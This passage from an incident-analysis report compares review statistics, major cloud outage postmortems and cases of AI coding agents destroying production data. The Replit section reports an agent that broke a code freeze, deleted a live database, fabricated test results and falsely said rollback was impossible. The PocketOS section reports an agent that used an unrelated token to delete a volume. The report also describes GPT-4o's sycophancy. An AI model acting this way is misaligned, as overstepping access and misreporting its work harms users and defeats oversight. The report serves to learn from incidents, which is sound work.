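Meta found that changes RADAR had approved caused incidents one fiftieth as often as others, and Anthropic's Claude Code team saw its share of reverts fall by more than 40%. These results seem to clash with the rise in incidents in Faros's data, but they have different denominators. An invented company shows how they could all be true:

| | Before AI agents | After: reviewed changes | After: unreviewed changes | After: all changes |
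| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes per month | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Incidents per month | 20 | 44 | 1 | 45 |
| Incidents per 1,000 changes | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The company could truthfully report that its unreviewed changes cause incidents one twenty-ninth as often as reviewed ones, that incidents per change have fallen by 10%, and that monthly incidents have risen by 125%. The rise in monthly incidents matters most to customers and on-call engineers. The difference between unreviewed and reviewed changes mainly reflects selection bias.

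Meta and Anthropic also have unusually strong tests and release systems, but it is disputed whether these protect a company. DORA's amplifier finding implies that they should, while Faros says that organisations with mature practices saw the same decline as everyone else. Faros's claim is hard to assess because its published findings don't give separate figures for strong and weak organisations. Its dataset may also include few teams like Meta's, since only about a tenth of it records how often teams deploy.

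Timing may explain some of the gap. Faros's first report covers two years ending in early 2026, while Anthropic's figures run from June to September 2026, when better models were writing the code.

Not every favourable result can be explained by the denominator. According to *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026), engineers at the credit-card company Imprint merge four times as many pull requests as two years ago. The company's total incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical incidents fell by 78%. But these are one company's own figures. A company in DX's data whose failure rate fell from 4% to 1% could report a 75% improvement, even if as many companies got worse as improved.

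Better evidence would come from tracking individual changes across many companies. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a dataset of 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, which the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton use. It includes GitHub activity and issues from Jira, a program for tracking work. Researchers could use records like these to compare reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar size and risk if the firms had also recorded which change caused each incident. They would still need a way to tell whether the person who approved a change had read it.

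## Incident reports: faults that monitoring missed or recovery spread

Post-incident reports follow a single fault from its cause to its repair. They show how monitoring, staged release and rollback fail, but not how often AI-written code fails, because companies mostly write them after serious failures. Microsoft said that AI played no part in its outage of November 2026, and the reports on three large cloud outages in autumn 2025 don't list AI-written code as a cause either. But a company that stops reviewing AI agents' changes would rely on the same safeguards that failed in these outages.

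### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft 365 customers around the world lost access to their e-mail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and the disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Teams, OneDrive, Copilot and other services also had problems, mostly in features that depend on e-mail.

The fault had been present since July, when Microsoft installed a Windows fix on its network gateway, the servers that pass customers' connections to its e-mail and many other services. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the fix could cause lock contention, in which parts of a program have to queue for shared data that only one of them can use at a time. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and under heavy load it used up a server's processor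 time and memory.

Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) notes that the test traffic also differed from real traffic. The fix passed these tests, then ran worldwide for over three months without trouble.

About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved automatically onto the gateway that serves e-mail. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of use, and then US working hours reached their peak. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report (Microsoft, 2026). In the final report, it also says the gateway could normally have handled all three conditions at once.

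When a server locked up, the system sent its traffic to servers that still worked. The extra load made those lock up too, and within two hours over 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

An invented example shows why this can happen so suddenly. Suppose a gateway has 100 servers, and a defect locks up any server that gets more than 130 requests a second. Normal traffic is 10,000 requests a second, or 100 per server. With 14 servers out of use, each of the others gets 116. Traffic from Teams then brings the total to 11,100, or 129 per server, and everything still works. If one more server fails for any reason, the remaining 85 get 131 each and all lock up.

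Servers that refused requests above their limit would prevent this collapse. The 85 servers would handle 11,050 requests a second and reject 50, so fewer than one request in 200 would fail. But engineers have to know the limit to set the threshold correctly, and a latent fault can lower the limit without anyone noticing.

Microsoft also had barriers to stop a failure in one region from spreading to others, but they didn't work. In *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, Endicott (2026) names their failure as one of the main causes.

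Detection was fairly quick. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports that Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread trouble began. Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. In the invented example, 20 restarted servers could safely take 2,600 requests a second, less than a quarter of the traffic, so something would have to hold back the rest. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure.

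Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote that the company's usual rollback, staged release and feature flags could not revert the change quickly because it was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour of the affected Windows code. They began installing it at 07:20, 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches.

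Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time before they bounced, much as Brown and Patterson's e-mail store delayed failure notices. Business customers eventually received all their queued mail, but some messages to personal mailboxes that had been inactive for over 30 days expired and were never delivered, and their senders got failure notices. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious messages after delivery.

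### Bake time and latent faults

Waiting longer at each release stage helps with faults that appear after enough time or enough requests, such as memory leaks. Microsoft's defect needed an unusual combination of conditions. If such a combination occurs at random about once every T days, the chance that a wait of t days includes it is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The table assumes that it occurs once every 100 days on average.

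| Wait | Chance that the fault appears |
| --- | --- |
| 12 hours, the longest single wait in Amazon's typical pipeline | 0.5% |
| 5 days, about as long as Amazon's whole release | 5% |
| 3 weeks | 19% |
| 300 days | 95% |

A company can't hold every change for 300 days, so it has to create the conditions that expose a defect itself. Microsoft could have tested the July fix on its newest servers. It could also have run a drill in one region, taking 14% of the servers out of use at the busiest hour and adding Teams traffic. The drill would probably have exposed the defect, but because the barriers between regions were faulty, it might have caused the same outage, so Microsoft would have needed to test the barriers first.

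Latent faults also accumulate. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a fault that takes an average of 100 days to surface. By Little's law, a company that makes 2,500 changes a day then has about 25 of these faults in production at any time, and one that makes 30,000 has about 300.

By then, restoring the version from before the change is usually impossible. At 2,500 changes a day, another 250,000 changes land within 100 days. A feature flag can still help if the old code remains and somebody has kept testing it. Teams often remove flags once a change seems stable, to avoid maintaining two versions of the code. Keeping them longer may be worthwhile for components that everything else depends on, such as a gateway.

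### Changes that reached everyone at once

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a file listing traits its software uses to distinguish automated visitors from people. A program generates a new list every five minutes. Each list goes to the whole network within minutes because attackers change their methods quickly, so it gets neither human review nor a staged release.

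Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that builds the list began to return duplicate rows, so the list grew from about 60 traits to more than 200. The software that reads it allowed at most 200. When newer versions of that software received the longer list, they crashed and returned errors to visitors.

Engineers were updating the database gradually, but this did not limit how many users the fault reached, because the query could run on any part of the database and its result went to every machine. If a fifth of the database had the new permissions, about a fifth of the lists would be bad. Each bad list could break the service worldwide until a good one replaced it, so the failure came and went.

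Customers saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Engineers took about two hours to find the cause. The repeated recoveries made them suspect an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. At 13:37, the team turned to restoring an earlier list, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

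The main obstacle to rollback was that engineers didn't know what to roll back. Telemetry made the problem worse, because the debugging tools used so much processor time recording the errors that responses slowed down.

A program could have stopped the bad list by counting its rows before sending it out. Cloudflare now plans to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere. A company that lets agents produce configuration files could adopt both measures with little effort.

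A month earlier, a large AWS outage in Northern Virginia had started without any new release. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race, a fault that depends on the order in which programs happen to finish. One program writes plans that list the network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Three copies of a second program apply these plans in DNS. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

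1. The first copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first copy finally applied its own plan, which by then was out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was so old, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

The first copy's check had been correct when it ran, but the program did not repeat it before writing. A rule against deleting the plan in use would also have prevented the loss of the addresses. The deletion left every copy unable to apply a new plan, so the automation could not recover until engineers stepped in.

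The outage began at 11:48 pm local time, and AWS's engineers began investigating at once. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. Customers could reconnect to DynamoDB by 2:40 am, but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm. The recovery time was just under three hours or about 14 and a half, depending on what AWS counts as restored service.

Most of the remaining time went on problems that the first failure had caused. AWS uses a management program to renew its claim, or lease, on each physical server before customers can start new virtual machines there. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many at once that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this, but they eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program.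 The program had renewed all the leases by 5:28 am.

Automatic recovery then made matters worse. New virtual machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks even when the equipment behind them was working, and the system removed healthy capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and connection errors cleared after engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9:36 am.

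AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove in this way. The limit helps when the servers are healthy and the checks are wrong. It would not have helped Microsoft's gateway, where servers had actually locked up and the remaining servers needed protection from excess traffic.

### When the known-good version is bad

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that carries traffic to websites and applications from more than 200 locations. Unlike Cloudflare's list, its new configurations went through several stages with health checks. A completed rollout updated a "last known good" snapshot for automatic rollback. The service still failed for over eight hours on 29 October 2025.

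Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* how a bad configuration passed the checks. Changes made under two versions of the control software combined to produce data that the servers could not handle safely. The servers loaded the data and reported success, so the rollout continued. A separate clean-up task later crashed them. By then the configuration had reached every site and was in the snapshot.

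A rollout normally took five to ten minutes. If it had five equal stages, each would have lasted at most two minutes, so a stage's own checks would have missed a crash that came three minutes after loading. Rechecking earlier stages, as Azure Front Door did, catches such a crash only if it happens before the rollout ends.

In an earlier review quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025), Microsoft attributed the 29 October failure to a software defect that had let deployments bypass the safety checks. Tiwari and colleagues instead describe a bypass in a separate outage on 9 October, when engineers overrode a block during a manual clean-up. Closing a bypass would not have prevented the 29 October failure if, as they say, the configuration passed the checks.

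Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the disruption began at 15:41 UTC and ended at 00:05. The first recovery step InfoQ lists was at 17:26, when Microsoft moved its management website off the service. Microsoft blocked further configuration changes at 17:30 and began the rollback at 17:40, two hours into the outage. Recovery took nearly six and a half more hours.

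A good configuration alone could not restore the service, because the crash had stopped the process that controls each server. Restarting that process meant reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

Microsoft has since changed both the checks and the recovery. Servers now finish all processing before they report success, which should expose a bad configuration within ten seconds. If the controlling process crashes, the processes that handle customers' traffic keep running on their existing configuration. Engineers can also return to any earlier snapshot, not only the latest. Another safeguard, Food Taster, tries each configuration in a separate process that carries no customer traffic.

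After the outage, Microsoft slowed configuration rollouts to about 45 minutes. This gives the checks more time, but a customer trying to block an attacker has to wait longer. Microsoft also moved some of its own critical services to a separate set of servers that runs a day-old configuration. A fault would have to stay hidden for a day to affect both sets. The online shop could apply the same idea by keeping several earlier releases and not labelling a new one "known good" until its slowest background tasks have run.

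### Faults that raise no errors

Some Cloudflare customers had a different failure during the same outage. Older versions of Cloudflare's software did not crash on the bad list, but they failed to calculate the scores that separate automated visitors from people, and gave every visitor a zero. Sites that blocked automated visitors then turned away real people. An error count could not show this, because blocking a visitor doesn't count as an error.

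Faults like this are common in AI products because a worse answer is still an answer. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026 attributes a decline in Claude Code's quality to three changes:

| Change | Purpose | Time live | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the default amount of reasoning | Shorter waits | 4 March–7 April (34 days) | Users found the agent less capable |
| Clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Faster return to a session | 26 March–10 April (15 days) | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful |
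| Instruct the agent to write less | Shorter answers | 16–20 April (4 days) | The quality of its code fell |

The first change would have looked like an improvement in a pipeline that monitored only response times. The second bug passed human review, AI review, automated tests and internal use at Anthropic, so requiring human review would not necessarily have helped.

Anthropic was slow to find the causes. The changes affected different users at different times, and the first two overlapped for 12 days, so the complaints looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's usual tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. When it ran a wider set of tests on the third change, one test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

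A company could look for such declines by running the same coding tasks on every release. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 57% one takes about 4,300 tasks per version, by the formula used for canaries. An AI company could afford this if a program can score the answers, but the tasks have to resemble what users do, including returning to an old session after an hour.

A canary release can also make the worse version look better. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and angry impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) reports that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released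 the update.

More traffic in the trial would not have solved this, because it would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and believes these weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The measure of success and the fault therefore both came from user approval, which is the problem guardrail metrics are meant to address.

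OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days. It first tried to fix it by changing the model's instructions, then began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored the old model but couldn't withdraw advice that people had already received and perhaps acted on.

Security flaws can stay hidden for much longer. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 200 tasks from real open-source projects, each asking for a feature that human developers had originally written with a security flaw. The researchers tested separately whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. Using Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent wrote working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%.

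About 83% of the working solutions had a security flaw. The rate for ordinary changes should be much lower, because the researchers chose tasks in which people had made such mistakes, and newer models may do better. All the working solutions could still have passed a canary, because legitimate customers would have got what they asked for.

Human review does not guarantee protection here either, since the developers' original flaws had got into these projects. Running security tests before the merge is a more direct protection, especially for code that handles logins, payments or files from strangers.

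### Which link failed

The cases differ in where the chain from detection to recovery broke:

| Case | Detection | Staging | Attribution | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 | About 20 minutes into the outage, but months after the change | The fault passed because its trigger was absent | Up to 15 hours, including writing the repair | **Failed:** the change was too old to roll back, and traffic overwhelmed restarted servers |
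| Cloudflare | 3 minutes | **Failed:** every new list went to the whole network | **Failed:** about 2 hours, partly spent suspecting an attack | 53 minutes for most traffic once the team chose rollback |
| AWS | Almost at once | One plan covered the whole region | 50 minutes | **Failed:** the automation jammed, and backlogs then lasted for hours |
| Azure Front Door | Under 2 hours | **Failed:** the checks finished before the crash | Under 2 hours | **Failed:** the snapshot was bad and reloading took 4.5 hours |
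| Claude Code | **Failed:** users complained before tests found the causes | The changes passed | **Failed:** several changes overlapped | Simple once Anthropic knew the cause |
| GPT-4o | **Failed:** about 2 days | **Failed:** trial users liked the worse model | Simple, because one recent update was responsible | About a day |
| Hidden security flaws | **Fails** until a test or an attacker finds them | The code works, so it passes | Possible after discovery | A repair closes the hole but can't recover stolen data |

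A faster rollback command would have helped only modestly in most of these cases. At Cloudflare it could have saved at most 53 minutes of the three hours before most traffic recovered, and for Claude Code it would have saved almost nothing. Azure Front Door needed a faster restart, and AWS and Microsoft needed ways to bring systems back without overwhelming them. A company that wants to test its own recovery should therefore rehearse a full restart with traffic waiting, and include a fault whose cause the engineers haven't been told.

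## Incident reports: AI agents and losses that could not be undone

In the outages at Microsoft, Cloudflare and AWS, most customers' data survived, so engineers could bring the services back. An AI agent that runs commands directly on production can destroy data, and rolling back the code doesn't restore it.

Four questions help in comparing such cases: whether telemetry could have triggered a response before the damage was complete, whether a way to undo the damage existed outside the agent's reach, whether a person reading the change would have stopped it, and what control somebody added afterwards. Most of the losses below turned out to be recoverable, although the people affected often didn't know that at the time.

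### Replit: a false report that rollback was impossible

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in place to prevent changes to the live system. According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent still deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

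Neither instruction limited what the agent could do. It still had write access to the live database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent followed it. Removing that access would have protected the data whatever the agent did.

The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent also fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed the claim at first, but Vanlightly recounts that he then tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

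The false claim damaged no data, but it could have made a recoverable loss permanent if Lemkin had accepted it. When an agent reports that a loss can't be undone, an engineer should therefore try to undo it, or ask the supplier, before believing the report. The fabricated results are a related problem, because a team relying on the agent's own tests might not have noticed anything wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company announced better rollback and separate databases for development and production. Separating the databases is the stronger change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

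### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, three days to recover

PocketOS sells booking software to car-rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match.
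2. It searched for another and found an API token, a key that lets one program give commands to another, in a file unrelated to its task.
3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider.
4. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume, which held the production database. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

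The deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups along with the volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Crane wrote the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" off site and that PocketOS got all its data back. The database was therefore not permanently lost, but the disruption to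 the rental companies that Saturday could not be undone.

Faster monitoring would not have helped. Even the fastest alert Google suggests takes about 52 seconds to fire in a complete outage with steady traffic and a 99.9% target, over 40 seconds longer than this deletion took.

A person would probably have refused a deletion that nobody had requested. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so someone who believed the agent was working in staging could have approved it. Crane suggests making the approver type the volume's name, which would help if the name made clear that the volume belonged to production.

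Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions, while Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer them, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. In both accounts, a token for managing web domains could delete the database.

The agent also had written rules against destructive actions. The rule it later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that stores versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" and wants the limits built into the hosting service.

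Many reports focused on the agent's written explanation, which listed the principles it had violated. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. Investigators can learn much more about why the deletion succeeded from the command and the token's permissions.

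Railway already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made by programs took effect at once. It has now extended the delay to programs and to the deletion of backups. Somebody still has to notice within those 48 hours. If an agent deletes a volume at five on a Friday afternoon, the deletion becomes final at five on Sunday, before anyone at a company that works only on weekdays is back at work. PocketOS would have been safe, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

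### DataTalks.Club: a person approved the command

According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which has taught over 100,000 people in its courses, and knows the infrastructure tool Terraform well enough to teach it. In a case Fortune (2026) covered in March, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the AWS infrastructure that the course platform used. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude had advised against sharing the infrastructure, but Grigorev didn't think two set-ups were worth the cost and trouble.

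Terraform creates and deletes servers, networks and databases, and records the ones it manages in a state file. A mistake in setting up a new laptop had left Grigorev with duplicate resources, and he asked Claude to remove them. Claude unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one that described the live course platform. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he didn't notice the swap.

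According to BestHub, Claude then suggested "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, and Grigorev approved it. The command worked as designed and deleted the live database, the network and the servers. The nightly snapshots were also missing from his AWS console.

Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his costs, and AWS found a snapshot that customers couldn't see. AWS restored it within 24 hours, and the course-answers table again held 1,943,200 rows.

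Grigorev is knowledgeable, and he read this command before approving it. With the newer state file, the command might have deleted only the duplicates. His approval could have protected the database only if he had also checked the list of resources that the command would delete. A reader's comment on his post praises him for now reviewing every such plan by hand.

### A comparison command that emptied the database

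In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, hosted by Supabase, and let the model run commands and fix problems on its own. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account from Reddit.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. To do this, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an out-of-date folder that lacked two of the tables, so those two no longer existed. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

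The agent destroyed the database within about ten minutes. It then stopped and reported the loss accurately, which gave the developer a better start on recovery than Lemkin had. Backups restored only part of the data. Other sources held most of the rest, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill its database.

A human reviewer might well have missed the danger here. The command's name, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison, and the dangerous part was a web address in one parameter. The reviewer would have had to know both that Prisma empties a shadow database and that this address belonged to the live site. A login that could only read the live database would have blocked the deletion even if nobody knew either fact. Prisma has since removed the shadow database and the reset command in version 8 of its tool.

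### A television season with no working backup

The only loss described here that nobody reversed was of video, not software. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of Sweden's version of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show, weeks before its release. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

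Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent was responsible. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave the agent more access than it needed.

Telemetry might have revealed the broken backup before the edit was deleted. An alarm could have gone off when the newest backup was more than a day old, or a weekly test could have tried to restore a file from it.

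### Amazon: disagreement over AI's part in outages

Amazon has far more engineers and stronger release systems, and the reports about it concern interrupted services more than deleted data. In February 2026, an Amazon spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an AWS tool for tracking cloud costs had failed in December. The *Financial Times* had reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", as GeekWire summarises the report.

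Amazon attributes the event to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access controls. It describes the interruption as brief, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customers inquired about it. According to The Decoder, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. The two sides agree that an AI tool was involved and disagree mainly about whether to blame the tool or its permissions. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

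Amazon called the claim that a second incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four of its most serious incidents in a week, according to the *Financial Times* report described by Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. NDTV relays figures that Business Insider took from internal documents:

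- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at the checkout. The fault caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers.
- On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

A draft document for an internal meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

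Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still describes the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than they should have. This reading is too narrow, because the wrong advice helped to start the outage, even if weak safeguards may explain its size.

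The two sides also differ on approvals. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, but Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with two reviewers for each change, more documentation and automated checks. The reset and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if these rules apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. Amazon's published reply doesn't mention the reset. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon disputes that senior engineers must approve every AI-assisted change.

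It remains unclear how many of the incidents since autumn 2025 were partly caused by AI-assisted changes, and whether Amazon ever planned or briefly applied the senior-approval rule. Both answers might be in the internal documents, but the public has seen only journalists' extracts.

Amazon's outage on 5 March lasted six hours. If orders failed at a steady rate, Amazon lost about 17,500 orders a minute, and restoring the site in ten minutes would have prevented about 97% of the loss. Some of Amazon's other incidents were harder to reverse. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes an internal account of corrupted data that took hours to undo, and of two-person approval that was missing or that people had bypassed.

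### The cases compared

| Case | Could telemetry have reacted in time? | Undo outside the agent's reach? | Would a human reader have stopped it? | Control added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Probably not | Yes, the platform's rollback | Probably | Separate databases, better rollback |
| PocketOS | No | Yes, Railway's off-site backups | Probably, if the request named the database | 48-hour delay on deletions by programs |
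| DataTalks.Club | Probably not | Yes, a snapshot held by AWS | No, a person approved it | Manual review of each plan |
| Supabase website | Probably not | In part | Doubtful | No shadow database in Prisma 8 |
| Television season | Only by exposing the failed backup beforehand | No, only the raw footage | Probably, if asked | Unknown |
| AWS cost tool | Unclear | Unclear, but service returned | Probably | Peer review for production access |
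| Amazon retail, 5 March | Yes, for most of the lost orders | Yes, though recovery took six hours | Possibly | Reported: two reviewers and more documentation |

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club each had a supplier that held a copy they didn't know about. A different supplier might not have kept one, so q in the loss formula depended partly on luck.

Judging by the human-review column, reviewers would have been less likely to prevent these losses than the press coverage implies. A person can easily reject an unrequested deletion, but the DataTalks.Club and Supabase commands looked reasonable unless the reviewer checked their targets. Removing the agent's ability to delete live data would have been more reliable than asking someone to read each command.

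Like the outage reports, these accounts are selective and can't show how often agents cause such losses. Many also come from people with a stake in the matter. Crane had contacted lawyers before writing, and Railway and Amazon were defending their products. The Supabase account rests on one person's post. Amazon told journalists it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. People also delete production databases by accident, so a fair comparison would need to include how often they do so.

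One well-documented case is enough to show that a loss can be complete before recovery begins. PocketOS's loss took nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's allegation, made in September 2026, that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files from a computer in 103 seconds. A company can find out whether it is exposed to the same kind of loss without knowing how often such losses occur across the industry. It can search the machines where its agents run for stored credentials, check whether any of those credentials could delete both the live data and the backups, and try restoring last night's backup.
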